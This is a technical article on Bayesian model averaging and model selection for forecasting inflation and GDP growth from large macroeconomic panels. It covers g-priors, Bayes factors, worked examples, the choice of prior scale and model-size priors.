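# Bayesian model averaging and selection with very many candidate predictors in macroeconomic forecasting

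## What does a macroeconomic forecaster average over, and why are there so many models?

Bayesian model averaging is a statistical method for forecasting when nobody knows which of many possible models is right. It uses the data to give each model a probability, then averages the models' forecasts using those probabilities as weights. Bayesian model selection starts from the same probabilities but forecasts from a single model, usually the most probable. Economists have used both methods to forecast inflation and growth in gross domestic product (GDP), where a forecaster may have a hundred or more economic series that could help and little theory for choosing among them.

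A model here is a linear regression on one subset of the candidate predictors. Dropping housing permits or adding the price of oil gives a different model. Most of the technical work in this field arises because there are so many possible subsets.

### The forecasting equation

Suppose that in period t a forecaster wants a value for y, say GDP growth, h periods later. The usual approach is to regress the later outcome on things already known today:

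y(t+h) = a + b₁x₁(t) + b₂x₂(t) + … + bₖxₖ(t) + e(t+h)

Here h is the forecast horizon, the x's are the predictors in this model, and e is the error. Forecasters call the equation "direct" because it reaches the target date in one step. Eklund and Karlsson (2007) point out in *An Embarrassment of Riches* that this avoids having to forecast the predictors. A model linking each quarter only to the next would need a forecast of next quarter's interest rates to forecast GDP a year ahead. But the direct approach requires a separate model for each horizon.

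A forecaster at the end of 1990 who wants to predict growth four quarters ahead can estimate the regression only from complete pairs of predictors and later growth. The last such pair matches predictors from the fourth quarter of 1989 with growth in the fourth quarter of 1990. The forecaster estimates the coefficients from the pairs up to that one, then applies them to the latest predictor values to forecast growth in the fourth quarter of 1991. The forecast origin is the date when the forecaster makes the forecast, here the end of 1990.

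Predictors can include lags, meaning earlier values of a series. An equation whose only predictors are present and past values of y is an autoregression, written AR(2) if it uses two such values. Growth and inflation depend a good deal on their own recent past, so autoregressions are hard to beat. Because they also need no other data, they are the standard benchmark.

To compare methods, researchers pick a past date, called the forecast origin, estimate everything with data up to that date, forecast, and record the error. They then move the origin forward one period and repeat. Koop and Potter (2003), in *Forecasting in Large Macroeconomic Panels Using Bayesian Model Averaging*, did this for US GDP growth and inflation from 1970 to 2000, at horizons of one, four and eight quarters. The test is "out of sample" because no forecast uses the outcome it predicts. The usual summary is the root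 mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Dividing a method's RMSE by the benchmark's gives the relative RMSE, and a value below 1 (or 100 percent) means the method beat the benchmark. Some papers report the ratio of mean squared errors without the square root, which makes the same gain look about twice as large. For example, a relative RMSE of 0.95 is a squared-error ratio of about 0.90.

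Koop and Potter gave their benchmark autoregression the number of lags that produced the lowest forecast error, which was two for both variables. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known this number, so the benchmark had a small advantage from hindsight.

### Many series, few quarters

The data come in panels, tables with one column per economic series and one row per month or quarter. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintains the two public panels that are now standard for the United States. The quarterly panel, FRED-QD (McCracken and Ng, 2021), has 248 series starting in 1959 and covers output, jobs, housing, prices, interest rates, exchange rates and the balance sheets of households and firms. The monthly panel, FRED-MD, has 128 series. When McCracken and Ng wrote, no quarterly series had more than 242 observations, and each year adds only four. Panels for other countries can be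 shorter. The Swedish panel that Eklund and Karlsson used has 77 series and 84 quarters.

Few of these series can go into a regression as published. The price level, for example, drifts upwards for decades. Forecasters therefore transform each series to make it roughly stationary, meaning that its average and variability stay stable over time. For most series, they use growth rates. For prices, the standard FRED-QD transformation is the change in inflation, but McCracken and Ng found that price forecasts were typically more accurate when they used statistical tests to choose each series' transformation. Forecasters choose the transformations before averaging over predictors, and the averaging does not normally account for that choice.

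The data a forecaster had on the day also differ from today's, because agencies publish some series late and revise many of them. The July 2019 edition of FRED-QD lacked 41 values for the second quarter of 2019, the August edition lacked 18, and the September edition lacked none. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page keeps the old monthly editions, or vintages, alongside those for 2026, so a researcher can rerun past forecasts with the figures available at the time. A test that uses today's revised figures for a 1990 forecast origin is weaker, even if the regression includes no later quarters.

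### Why not use everything?

A single regression on all the series would have 248 predictors and only 242 observations, so ordinary least squares would have no unique answer. Infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the past perfectly. Including two lags of every series makes this worse by doubling the number of columns.

A regression on 100 predictors is possible, but the coefficients are very imprecise. Macroeconomic series move together, and it is hard to separate the effects of two predictors that rise and fall at the same time. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each coefficient is about ten times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti (2026), in *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, call such strong collinearity "the rule rather than the exception" in large systems where each variable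 depends on the past of all the others. Their remedy is a penalised regression that shrinks small coefficients to exactly zero, and they try it on US inflation with FRED-MD.

Fit to past data is a poor guide here. Koop and Potter regressed GDP growth on 10 summary variables built from their panel and explained 23 percent of the variation in growth. With 100 summary variables, they explained 78 percent. But they had only about 165 quarters of data, and in a sample of that size 100 columns of random noise would on average appear to explain about 60 percent. Some of the improvement may be real, since 15 of the 100 coefficients had t-statistics above two in absolute value and chance alone would produce about five. Even so, under textbook conditions (independent, normally distributed data), estimating 100 coefficients from 165 observations makes the typical forecast error about 1.6 times as large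 as it would be if the coefficients were known.

The summary variables in that exercise were factors, here meaning principal components. Each factor is a weighted sum of all the series. The weights are chosen so that the first factor captures as much of the panel's total variation as possible, the second captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. In FRED-QD, McCracken and Ng found that seven factors account for about half of the variation in all 248 series. The first follows employment and industrial production, the second follows forward-looking series such as interest rate spreads and housing permits, and the third follows consumer prices. A forecaster can regress GDP growth on a handful of factors instead of hundreds of series.

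Factors shrink the problem but don't settle which predictors to use. The calculation that builds them doesn't use the variable being forecast, as Eklund and Karlsson note, so the largest factor need not be the most useful. Most researchers keep the few largest factors. Koop and Potter objected that this can include irrelevant factors and exclude small but useful ones. When they allowed any combination of factors in forecasting inflation, one version of their procedure chose factors 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 11. A forecaster who doesn't select factors by size must again choose a subset.

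### Counting the models

Each candidate predictor is either in a model or out of it. Two candidates give four models, three give eight, and K candidates give 2^K, counting the model with no predictors. The set of all these models is the model space. The table shows how long it would take to evaluate every model if each one took a thousandth of a second.

| Candidate predictors | Number of models | Time to evaluate all of them |
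|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | 36,000 years |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^19 years |

A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more predictors in the same time. A forecasting test also repeats the whole calculation for every forecast origin and horizon. Koop and Potter's test required hundreds of repetitions for each version of the method.

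Limiting the size of the models helps up to a point. With 100 candidates there are about 79 million models with five predictors or fewer, and a computer at the speed assumed above could evaluate them in 22 hours. Allowing up to ten predictors raises the time to roughly 600 years. About 96 percent of all the models that can be formed from 100 candidates have between 40 and 60 predictors, so a forecaster who considers all models equally likely beforehand is, perhaps without meaning to, favoring very large regressions.

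### From probabilities to a forecast

Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how to revise a probability after seeing data. Applied to models, it makes the posterior probability of a model proportional to its prior probability, the one it had before anyone looked at the data, times the probability that the model gave to the data actually observed:

p(M | data) = p(M) × p(data | M) / [sum of the same product over all models]

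The term p(data | M) is the marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over the possible values of the model's coefficients instead of using only the best-fitting ones. The sum in the denominator has 2^K terms and makes the probabilities add up to one.

Bayesian model averaging multiplies each model's forecast by that model's posterior probability and adds up the results. An invented example with two candidate predictors, an interest rate spread and housing permits, shows how this can differ from model selection.

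| Model | Posterior probability | Growth forecast (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither predictor | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Spread only | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Permits only | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The averaged forecast is 1.38 percent. Selecting the model with the highest posterior probability gives 1.0 percent, although that model's probability is only 0.4. Forecasters can also select a model using posterior inclusion probabilities. A predictor's inclusion probability is the total probability of all the models that contain it, which is 0.6 for the spread and 0.5 for permits. The median probability model contains every predictor whose inclusion probability is at least 0.5. Here it contains both predictors and gives a forecast of 1.2 percent, but it is only the third most probable of the four models.

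Averaging also changes how uncertain the forecast is. In *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023) describe the average as a weighted mixture of the probability distributions that the models give for the future outcome. Suppose each of the four models above has a forecast standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The mixture's standard deviation is about 1.07 points, because their mean forecasts also differ. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, criticises selection for ignoring the uncertainty that comes from differences between models, and so typically overstating how precise a forecast is. He allows that selection may be appropriate when the aim is to identify the true model and the model space is known to contain it, but inflation forecasters are rarely in that position.

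RMSE measures only the accuracy of a forecast's centre. To evaluate the whole distribution, forecasters use the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so a higher score is better. Suppose two normal forecasts of growth are both centred on 2 percent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 percentage points. Their RMSE is the same whatever the outcome, but their log scores differ. If growth is 2 percent, the narrower forecast scores −0.23 and the wider one −0.92. If growth is 4 percent, the narrower forecast scores −8.23 and the wider one −2.92.

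### Where the method came from

Combining forecasts is older than Bayesian model averaging. The lecture slides *BMA* (2006) date the first mention of combining models to 1963 and its use in economic forecasting to 1969. The economist Edward Leamer set out the Bayesian method in 1978, but it was little used in practice until the 1990s, when computing power and simulation methods became adequate. Steel, in *Bayesian Model Averaging and Forecasting*, credits Min and Zellner (1993) with showing that averaging by posterior probability minimises the expected squared forecast error, provided the set of models is exhaustive. Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting made the corresponding case for the log score in 1997.

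Large macroeconomic panels came a few years later. In August 2002 the Swedish central bank issued Jacobson and Karlsson's working paper *Finding Good Predictors for Inflation*, which forecast Swedish consumer price inflation with some 80 quarterly series. Koop and Potter's paper, which used 162 US series, followed in March 2003. Koop and Potter wrote that they knew of no earlier use of model averaging for forecasting with panels of this kind, but the Swedish paper predates theirs. Both papers reached journals in 2004.

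Jacobson and Karlsson averaged over models that each used a subset of the economic series as predictors, so their inclusion probabilities referred to recognisable indicators. Koop and Potter first turned their series, with two lags of each, into factors and then averaged over models that used subsets of the factors. This made the computation easier, because factors are uncorrelated with one another, but a probability attached to the eleventh factor is much harder to interpret than one attached to housing permits.

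## How is the posterior probability of one model computed?

The two early studies of large panels, by Jacobson and Karlsson and by Koop and Potter, gave the regression coefficients a g-prior. This prior is attractive largely because it lets forecasters compute a model's marginal likelihood with a short formula. The formula needs only the number of observations, the number of predictors, the model's R² (the share of the outcome's variation that the regression explains) and one constant that the forecaster chooses.

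### The model and its priors

Take a model with k predictors and T observations, where y is the column of outcomes and X has one column per predictor:

y = a + Xb + e

The errors e are independent and normal, with mean zero and variance σ². The forecaster first subtracts each predictor's own average from it, so that the intercept a is the average outcome and means the same thing in every model. The priors are:

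- for the coefficients b, a normal distribution with mean zero and variance cσ²(X'X)⁻¹
- for the intercept a, a flat prior
- for σ, a density proportional to 1/σ, which is flat in the logarithm of σ.

The matrix σ²(X'X)⁻¹ is the sampling variance of the ordinary least squares estimates, so the prior has the same correlations as those estimates but c times the variance. With c = 100, the prior contains a hundredth as much information about the coefficients as the data do. If there are also 100 observations, that is about as much information as one observation provides. The next section covers how to choose c.

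Steel argues that the prior may depend on X, as long as it does not use y, because the regression only describes y given X. This argument applies less clearly to past values of y, which are both predictors and outcomes. Koop and Potter treat them like the intercept, including them in every model with flat priors.

### Deriving the formula

Computing the marginal likelihood requires integrating out a, b and σ. Integrating over the intercept replaces y with its deviations from the mean and reduces the effective number of observations from T to T − 1.

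For the coefficients, let b̂ be the least squares estimates, SSR the sum of squared residuals and TSS the total sum of squared deviations of y from its average. The likelihood and the prior together depend on b through

SSR + (b − b̂)'X'X(b − b̂) + b'X'Xb/c

Completing the square turns this into

S + [(1 + c)/c] (b − b̃)'X'X(b − b̃)

where b̃ = [c/(1 + c)] b̂ and S = SSR + (TSS − SSR)/(1 + c). The vector b̃ is the posterior mean of the coefficients. It shrinks the least squares estimates slightly towards zero, keeping 99 percent of their size when c = 100. Integrating over b removes the second term and leaves a factor of (1 + c)^(−k/2). Each coefficient contributes (1 + c)^(−1/2), which is the ratio of its posterior standard deviation to its prior standard deviation.

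Integrating over σ then gives S^(−(T−1)/2). Because SSR = (1 − R²) × TSS, S equals TSS × [1 + c(1 − R²)]/(1 + c). The model with no predictors has k = 0 and S = TSS. Dividing by its marginal likelihood cancels everything the two models share:

B = (1 + c)^(−k/2) × {[1 + c(1 − R²)]/(1 + c)}^(−(T−1)/2)

*Mixtures of g Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection* (Liang, Paulo and colleagues, 2008) gives the same result in a slightly rearranged form. It computes posterior probabilities using Bayes' rule, but replaces the marginal likelihood with a Bayes factor, B, which is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods.

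The first part of the formula lowers B for larger models. With c = 100, each extra predictor multiplies it by 1/√101, or about a tenth. The second part raises B for models that fit better, and it grows quickly with R² because the exponent contains the number of observations. With T = 100 and c = 100, a model with one predictor has the same B as the empty model when its R² is about 0.046. This corresponds to a t-statistic of about 2.2, slightly above the cutoff for the usual 5 percent significance test.

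The marginal likelihood penalizes larger models without a separate penalty term, because it averages the likelihood over the prior. Adding a predictor never worsens the best fit, but it spreads the prior over more combinations of coefficient values, most of which fit badly. The average can therefore fall even when the best fit improves.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two candidate predictors, A and B, with T = 100, c = 100 and equal prior probabilities for the four models. The regression on A alone has an R² of 0.10, the regression on B alone has 0.09, and the regression on both has 0.12.

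For A, the expression in braces is (1 + 100 × 0.90)/101 = 91/101, or 0.901. Raising it to the power −49.5 gives 174. Multiplying by the size penalty of 0.0995 gives a Bayes factor of 17.3 against the empty model. The other rows follow in the same way. The forecasts in the last column are invented.

| Model | Size penalty | Reward for fit | Ratio to empty model | Posterior probability | Forecast (percent) |
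|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 2.0 |
| A only | 0.0995 | 174 | 17.3 | 0.52 | 2.6 |
| B only | 0.0995 | 101 | 10.1 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.0099 | 524 | 5.2 | 0.15 | 2.3 |

The ratios add up to 33.6, and dividing each by this total gives the probabilities. The averaged forecast is 0.52 × 2.6 + 0.30 × 1.8 + 0.15 × 2.3 + 0.03 × 2.0, or 2.30 percent. Selecting the most probable model instead gives a forecast of 2.6 percent.

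The model with both predictors fits best but is only third in probability. Adding B to A would have to raise R² to about 0.141 for the larger model to be as probable as the model with A alone, but it raises R² only to 0.12. A and B largely duplicate each other, and a correlation of about 0.59 between them would produce these R² values.

A small difference in fit matters much more in a long sample. Here A's R² is one percentage point higher than B's, and A is 1.7 times as probable. With 400 observations, c = 400 and the same R² values, A would be about nine times as probable. The weights can therefore concentrate on a few models even when the models fit almost equally well.

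### Why only shared parameters can have flat priors

A flat prior over all real numbers is improper because its total probability is infinite instead of one. Its height is arbitrary, since a height of 1 describes ignorance as well as a height of 100. The choice of height does no harm within a single regression, because it cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the posterior to add up to one.

The height of a flat prior does not always cancel when comparing models. The heights of the priors on the intercept and σ multiply every model's marginal likelihood by the same number, so they disappear from the ratios. But the height of a flat prior on A's coefficient would affect only the two models that contain A. By changing it from 1 to 100, the forecaster could multiply the odds of the model with only A against the empty model by 100 without any new data. Liang and colleagues describe the resulting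 probabilities as indeterminate.

Setting c very high does not avoid this. In the example, raising c to 1,000,000 lowers A's ratio to the empty model from 17.3 to 0.18, so A now looks less plausible than the empty model, even though the data and the fit are the same.

Forecasters often want every model to share some predictors, usually recent values of the outcome. Koop and Potter regress the outcome and all the candidate predictors on these shared variables, then work with the residuals. R² then measures how much of the remaining variation in the outcome the candidates explain. The formula stays the same, except that T − 1 becomes T minus the number of shared coefficients, which is T − 3 with an intercept and two lags.

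### Notation that can mislead

The letter g has two meanings in this literature, and one is the reciprocal of the other. Steel, like Liang and colleagues, uses g for what is called c here. In Koop and Potter's paper, g is 1/c, and so is the corresponding symbol in *Benchmark Priors for Bayesian Model Averaging*, by Fernández, Ley and Steel. Their g = 1/T is therefore the same prior as c = T. Someone who took g = 0.01 from one of those two papers and entered it as c = 0.01 would get probabilities close to a quarter for all four models in the example, because such a tight prior keeps the coefficients close to zero.

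Jacobson and Karlsson's working paper also misprints the exponent of the size penalty as −k instead of −k/2. Using −k in the example would raise the probability of the empty model from 0.03 to 0.26. Eklund and Karlsson give the exponent as −(k + 1)/2 because they put a g-prior on the intercept too. The extra −1/2 contributes the same factor for every model, so it cancels. Their fit term also differs slightly, with T in place of T − 1.

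### Inclusion probabilities and the median probability model

In the example, the posterior inclusion probability is 0.52 + 0.15 = 0.67 for A and 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 for B. Only A reaches one half, so the median probability model contains A alone, as does the top model. The two models are always the same when one model has more than half of the total probability.

Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal Predictive Model Selection*, introduced the median probability model for forecasters who must use one model repeatedly. A single model's expected squared error equals a constant plus the squared distance between its forecast and the averaged forecast. The best single model is therefore the one whose forecasts are closest to the average, which need not be the most probable model. They prove that the best model is the median probability model when the predictors are uncorrelated and the priors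 meet some conditions.

Macroeconomic predictors are usually correlated, and the example shows that the best choice can then be neither the top model nor the median probability model, though the difference in error is small. If future predictor values resemble past ones, using A alone adds about 1.1 percent of the outcome's variance to the expected squared error, compared with averaging. The model with both predictors adds only about 0.5 percent, despite its probability of 0.15.

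Near-duplicates cause more trouble. Suppose the candidates are three almost identical price indexes, and a regression on any combination of them has an R² of 0.10. With the same T, c and equal model priors, the formula gives each index an inclusion probability of only 0.36, because the three are close substitutes and divide the probability among them. The median probability model therefore leaves out all three, even though the probability that at least one belongs in the regression is 0.98.

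Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, found the same weakness when they analysed duplicated predictors. If the median probability model drops every copy although at least one probably belongs, it is no longer the best single model. They still favour it overall, because correlation reduces its accuracy slightly but reduces the top model's accuracy more. However, their numerical comparison covers only two predictors, and a panel with a dozen similar employment series is a harder case. As well as looking at each series' inclusion probability, a forecaster should add up the probability of all models that contain at least one series from a group.

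### How uncertain is the averaged forecast?

Let p(j) be the posterior probability of model j, f(j) its forecast and v(j) the variance of its forecast distribution. Let f̄ be the averaged forecast. The variance of the future outcome is then

Var = Σ p(j) v(j) + Σ p(j) [f(j) − f̄]²

The first sum is the average variance within the models, and the second measures how much their forecasts disagree. The formula appears in *Bayesian model averaging*, a widely used tutorial by Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues. Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, derive the formula from the law of total variance, a standard result in probability. They also show that applying the law again splits the first sum into variance from future shocks and variance from not knowing the coefficients.

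These quantities all have closed forms under the g-prior. Fernández and colleagues show that each model's forecast distribution is a Student t with T − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on the average outcome plus the predictors' contribution, calculated with slightly shrunken coefficients.

In the example, the squared disagreements are 0.09 for A, 0.25 for B, almost nothing for the model with both predictors, and 0.09 for the empty model. Weighting them by the posterior probabilities gives a between-model variance of 0.124, or a standard deviation of about 0.35 percentage points. Well over half of the variance comes from model B, which has a fairly high probability and a forecast half a point below the average.

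The within-model parts depend on how variable the outcome is. If growth had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points over the sample, the full decomposition would be:

| Source of uncertainty | Variance |
|---|---|
| Future shocks | 3.69 |
| Unknown coefficients, given the model | 0.07 |
| Disagreement between models | 0.12 |
| Total | 3.88 |

The total corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.97 points. A forecaster who selected A and ignored the other models would report 1.94, so the interval for a single quarter's growth hardly changes. The difference is larger for expected growth, which leaves out the future shock. Its standard deviation is 0.27 points if the forecaster treats A as the true model and 0.44 if the forecaster includes the other models.

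More data reduce the coefficient part roughly in proportion to 1/T. Dustin and Clarke point out that the between-model part vanishes only if one model takes all the probability or if all models with appreciable probability make the same forecast. The between-model part also covers only the models in the model space. If every candidate regression fails to predict a financial crisis, their agreement will make the forecast look safer than it is.

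### The BIC approximation

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, offers a rougher way to get model probabilities. For a normal regression it is, up to a constant shared by all models,

BIC = T ln(1 − R²) + k ln T

and lower values are better. Taking exp(−BIC/2) gives an approximate ratio to the empty model:

B ≈ T^(−k/2) × (1 − R²)^(−T/2)

This is very close to the g-prior formula with c = T. In the example, the approximate ratios are 19.4 for A, 11.2 for B and 6.0 for both. The probabilities are 0.52 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.16 for both and 0.03 for the empty model, so only one of them changes at two decimal places.

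The approximation replaces the log-likelihood with a quadratic curve around its highest point and drops the terms that do not grow with T, including the coefficients' prior. A forecaster therefore needs only each model's maximum likelihood and number of parameters. But the dropped terms do not generally shrink as the sample grows, so a probability ratio can be off by a fixed factor even in a long sample. Fernández and colleagues show that with c = T the logarithm of the exact Bayes factor behaves like BIC in large samples.

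The resemblance is much weaker when the model is large relative to the sample. With 100 observations, 50 predictors and an R² of 0.9, BIC makes the model as probable as the one with no predictors, while the exact formula with c = 100 makes it about 280 times less probable. Forecasters with large macroeconomic panels therefore have good reason to use the exact formula when they can.

### When there is no closed form

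The formula assumes a linear regression, errors with constant variance and a prior that can be combined with the likelihood analytically. Martin and colleagues note that analytical results are available for models of this kind, while others require Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws random samples from the posterior. Forecasters often replace the constant-variance assumption with stochastic volatility, which lets the error variance vary randomly over time. Stochastic volatility has become popular in macroeconomic forecasting, and models used to forecast inflation often include it.

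With stochastic volatility, each period has its own unknown variance, so a sample of 100 quarters adds 100 linked unknowns to every model. No formula integrates them all out, so the forecaster can no longer calculate a model's probability from its R². Each model needs a separate simulation to estimate its marginal likelihood, and the estimate contains simulation error. Repeating this for millions of models is rarely practical.

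Alternatively, a single simulation can move between models, and each model's probability is estimated from how often the simulation visits it. Fernández and colleagues point to reversible jump MCMC, which draws the coefficients and the model together and can handle models with different numbers of coefficients. They also describe an approach that keeps every predictor in the regression but gives the coefficient of an "excluded" predictor a very tight prior around zero. The forecaster must choose both a tight and a loose prior variance, and the results are often sensitive to that choice. When the two variances are very different, the simulation can also move slowly between models.

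When there are 10^30 possible models, visit frequencies are much less reliable than exact ratios, because the simulation will never visit most models and will visit many others only once or twice. The forecaster can also check the simulation by comparing the visit frequencies with the models' exact relative probabilities from the closed form. Koop and Potter used only constant-variance regressions because even their fast search was computationally demanding.

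Constant variance is a restrictive assumption for data that include both calm decades and deep recessions. The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful for forecasts more than one period ahead. In a direct four-quarter regression, neighbouring errors contain some of the same shocks, so 100 observations hold less information than 100 independent ones. The formula ignores this overlap, so it tends to overstate the probability of the leading models.

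## How do the priors decide which models get weight?

A forecaster has to choose two priors, one for the coefficients and one for the models. With the g-prior, the first choice comes down to the scale c. The simplest model prior also needs only one number, theta (θ), the probability that any given predictor belongs in the model. If predictors enter independently, a model with k of the K candidates has prior probability θ^k × (1 − θ)^(K−k). Steel combines this with the marginal likelihood to get the posterior odds of model i against model j:

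odds = [θ/(1 − θ)]^(kᵢ−kⱼ) × (1 + c)^(−(kᵢ−kⱼ)/2) × {[1 + c(1 − Rᵢ²)]/[1 + c(1 − Rⱼ²)]}^(−(T−1)/2)

The part with θ comes from the model prior, the part with R² rewards fit, and the part between them is the penalty that c puts on model size.

The choice of priors matters even in a long sample. A useless predictor usually has a t-statistic between −2 and 2, whether there are 100 observations or 1,000, so it has little effect on the fit term. Whether it is included therefore depends largely on the priors.

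### The standard choices of c

The table applies four common choices to a panel about the size of Koop and Potter's, with T = 165 quarters and K = 162 series. The third column shows the factor by which adding a predictor changes a model's odds if that predictor does not improve the fit. The fourth shows the t-statistic at which a one-predictor model becomes as probable as the empty model, when the two have equal prior probability.

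| Choice | Value of c | Size penalty | t-statistic needed | Similar information criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 13 | 0.27 | 1.7 | BIC with half its penalty |
| (ln T)³ | 133 | 0.086 | 2.2 | Hannan–Quinn |
| T | 165 | 0.078 | 2.3 | BIC |
| K² | 26,244 | 0.006 | 3.2 | Risk inflation criterion |

The choice c = K² comes from the risk inflation criterion of Dean Foster and Edward George, which guards against the worst-case increase in prediction error from having to search for the right predictors. The number of candidates matters because a search through many useless series will turn up some that look predictive. If all 162 series were useless and independent, about four would pass the 2.3 threshold by chance, but usually none would pass 3.2.

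Fernández, Ley and Steel recommend setting c to the larger of T and K². With 165 quarters, K² is larger once there are 13 candidates, so their rule nearly always gives c = K² in a large macroeconomic panel.

A forecaster can also estimate c from the data by choosing the value that maximises the marginal likelihood, which is called empirical Bayes. This breaks the rule that a prior should not use the outcomes. The "local" version sets a separate c for each model, equal to the larger of F − 1 and zero, where F is the usual F-statistic for the model's predictors. For example, a model with a single predictor and an R² of 0.10 in 100 observations has an F of 10.9, so c is 9.9. The model is then 34 times as probable as the empty one, compared with 17 times when c = 100.

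A serious weakness of the local version is that it can never rate a model below the empty model, because the choice of the best c includes c = 0, where every model has the same marginal likelihood as the empty one. Steel reports simulations by Li and Clyde, in a broader class of regressions, where the method almost always selected the model with every predictor when none of them mattered.

The "global" version estimates a single c for all models. Koop and Potter took this approach, and their estimates for model averaging ranged from about 7 to 50, all far below T, depending on the variable they forecast and the model prior.

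The fully Bayesian alternative is to put a prior on c itself, called a hyperprior, and average each model's marginal likelihood over the possible values of c. In one version of the hyper-g prior of Liang and colleagues, c has density ½(1 + c)^(−3/2), which puts half of the probability below c = 3 and a tenth above 100. With either empirical Bayes or a hyperprior, the effective c depends on how well the predictors fit, so neither matches an information criterion with a fixed penalty.

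### Why a very loose prior favours small models

As c grows, the probability shifts toward the empty model regardless of the data. Statisticians call this the Bartlett paradox or the Lindley paradox, after Maurice Bartlett's 1957 comment on a paper by Dennis Lindley.

A loose prior favors the empty model because it puts most of its probability on huge coefficients. For a single predictor, the prior standard deviation is √c times the standard error of the estimate. Suppose the estimate is three standard errors from zero. With c = 165, about 12 percent of the prior probability lies within two standard errors of that estimate. With c = 26,244 the share is about 1 percent, and with c = 1,000,000 it is under 0.2 percent. The marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over the whole prior, so it falls as the prior spreads out. The empty model's marginal likelihood stays the same because that model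 has no coefficient on the predictor.

Koop and Potter's results show how strongly the choice of c can affect model size. With equal prior probability for every model, the posterior expected number of factors in the regression for GDP growth was 90.5 when c = T and 4.1 when c = K².

A fixed c also causes what Liang and colleagues call the information paradox. As a model's fit becomes perfect, its odds against the empty model should grow without limit, but they level off at (1 + c)^((T−1−k)/2). This ceiling is extremely high for a small model. It could matter only for a model with nearly as many predictors as observations, and a sensible model prior would make such a model very improbable.

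### Equal probability for every model is not neutral

Setting θ = ½ gives every model the same prior probability, and so favours large models far more than most forecasters would. With 162 candidates, the prior expected number of predictors is 81, with a standard deviation of about 6.4. The prior probability of ten or fewer is about 5 × 10^−34.

The obvious fix is to lower θ. A forecaster who expects seven predictors can set θ = 7/162, so that each extra predictor multiplies a model's prior probability by θ/(1 − θ) = 7/155, or about 1/22. However, the standard deviation of the model size is then only 2.6, so the forecaster is claiming to know quite precisely how many predictors are relevant.

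Ley and Steel (2008), in *On the Effect of Prior Assumptions in Bayesian Model Averaging*, recommend treating θ as unknown and giving it a beta distribution, which makes the prior on model size beta-binomial. They fix the beta distribution's first parameter at 1 and set the second to b = (K − m)/m, where m is the expected number of predictors. The forecaster still supplies only m. Averaging over θ gives the prior odds of a model with k + 1 predictors against one with k:

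(k + 1)/(K − k − 1 + b)

When m = K/2, b is 1 and every model size from 0 to K is equally probable. The table shows the prior odds of adding one predictor when K = 162.

| Model prior | To an empty model | To a model with 5 | To a model with 20 | To a model with 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| θ = 7/162 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Beta-binomial, m = 7 | 0.005 | 0.034 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
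| Beta-binomial, m = 81 | 0.006 | 0.038 | 0.15 | 0.99 |

The beta-binomial prior penalizes the first predictor heavily and later ones less. If 20 predictors are already in the model, θ is probably not tiny, so a twenty-first is more plausible. The choice of m also matters much less. Moving m from 7 to 81 changes the odds in the table by about a quarter at most, whereas with a fixed θ it multiplies them by 22.

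The prior also gives large models much more probability than a fixed θ with the same mean does. With m = 7, models with more than 20 predictors get a probability of about 6 percent, compared with less than 1 in 100,000 under the fixed θ.

The beta-binomial prior also adjusts for the number of candidate predictors. With m = K/2, the prior odds of adding a given first predictor are 1/K, so doubling the number of candidates halves them. With θ fixed at ½, the odds stay at 1 however many useless series the forecaster adds to the panel.

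Ley and Steel recommend combining this prior with c = K², but that combination penalises searching over many predictors twice. In the 162-series panel with m = 81, a single predictor needs a t-statistic of about 4.6, or an R² of 0.12, for its model to have the same posterior probability as the empty model. With c = T, it needs a t-statistic of about 4.0. Macroeconomic predictors are often weaker than that, so a forecaster who follows this recommendation should expect small models.

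### Why one number cannot set both size and shrinkage

The parameter c sets both the penalty on large models and the shrinkage of the least squares estimates, which are multiplied by c/(1 + c). A forecaster who leaves θ at ½ therefore cannot choose the two separately. Penalising each extra predictor by a factor of 162 requires c = 26,244, which leaves the estimates almost completely unshrunk. Shrinking the estimates by an eighth requires c = 7, which penalises each extra predictor by a factor of only 2.8.

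The g-prior also implies an assumption about how predictable the outcome is. Averaged over the sample, the prior variance of the combined contribution of k predictors is ck/T times the error variance. With c = T and ten predictors, the forecaster assumes that the predictors contribute ten times as much variance as the errors, which means an R² of about 0.91, far too high to expect for GDP growth.

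A more modest forecaster might expect an R² of about 0.3 regardless of the number of predictors. Then c must be about 14 in a model with five predictors and about 1.4 in a model with 50. The prior needs heavy shrinkage and a high inclusion probability θ if there are many small effects, but light shrinkage and a low θ if there are a few large ones. No single c can allow for both possibilities, which is why Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri's prior treats the inclusion probability and the amount of shrinkage separately.

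### What near-duplicate series do

All of these model priors treat the candidates alike, but macroeconomic panels contain many series that measure much the same thing. Koop and Potter describe a panel used by the economists James Stock and Mark Watson that had 28 series on employment and nine on retail and manufacturing sales, among up to 215 predictors. If a forecaster expects a model to include seven of 215 predictors, and each enters independently, the prior probability that the model contains at least one series of a given type is 0.60 for employment and 0.26 for sales, only because the panel has more employment series.

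The series in a group still share the probability after the data come in, so near-duplicates can make the group look too important and each member not important enough.

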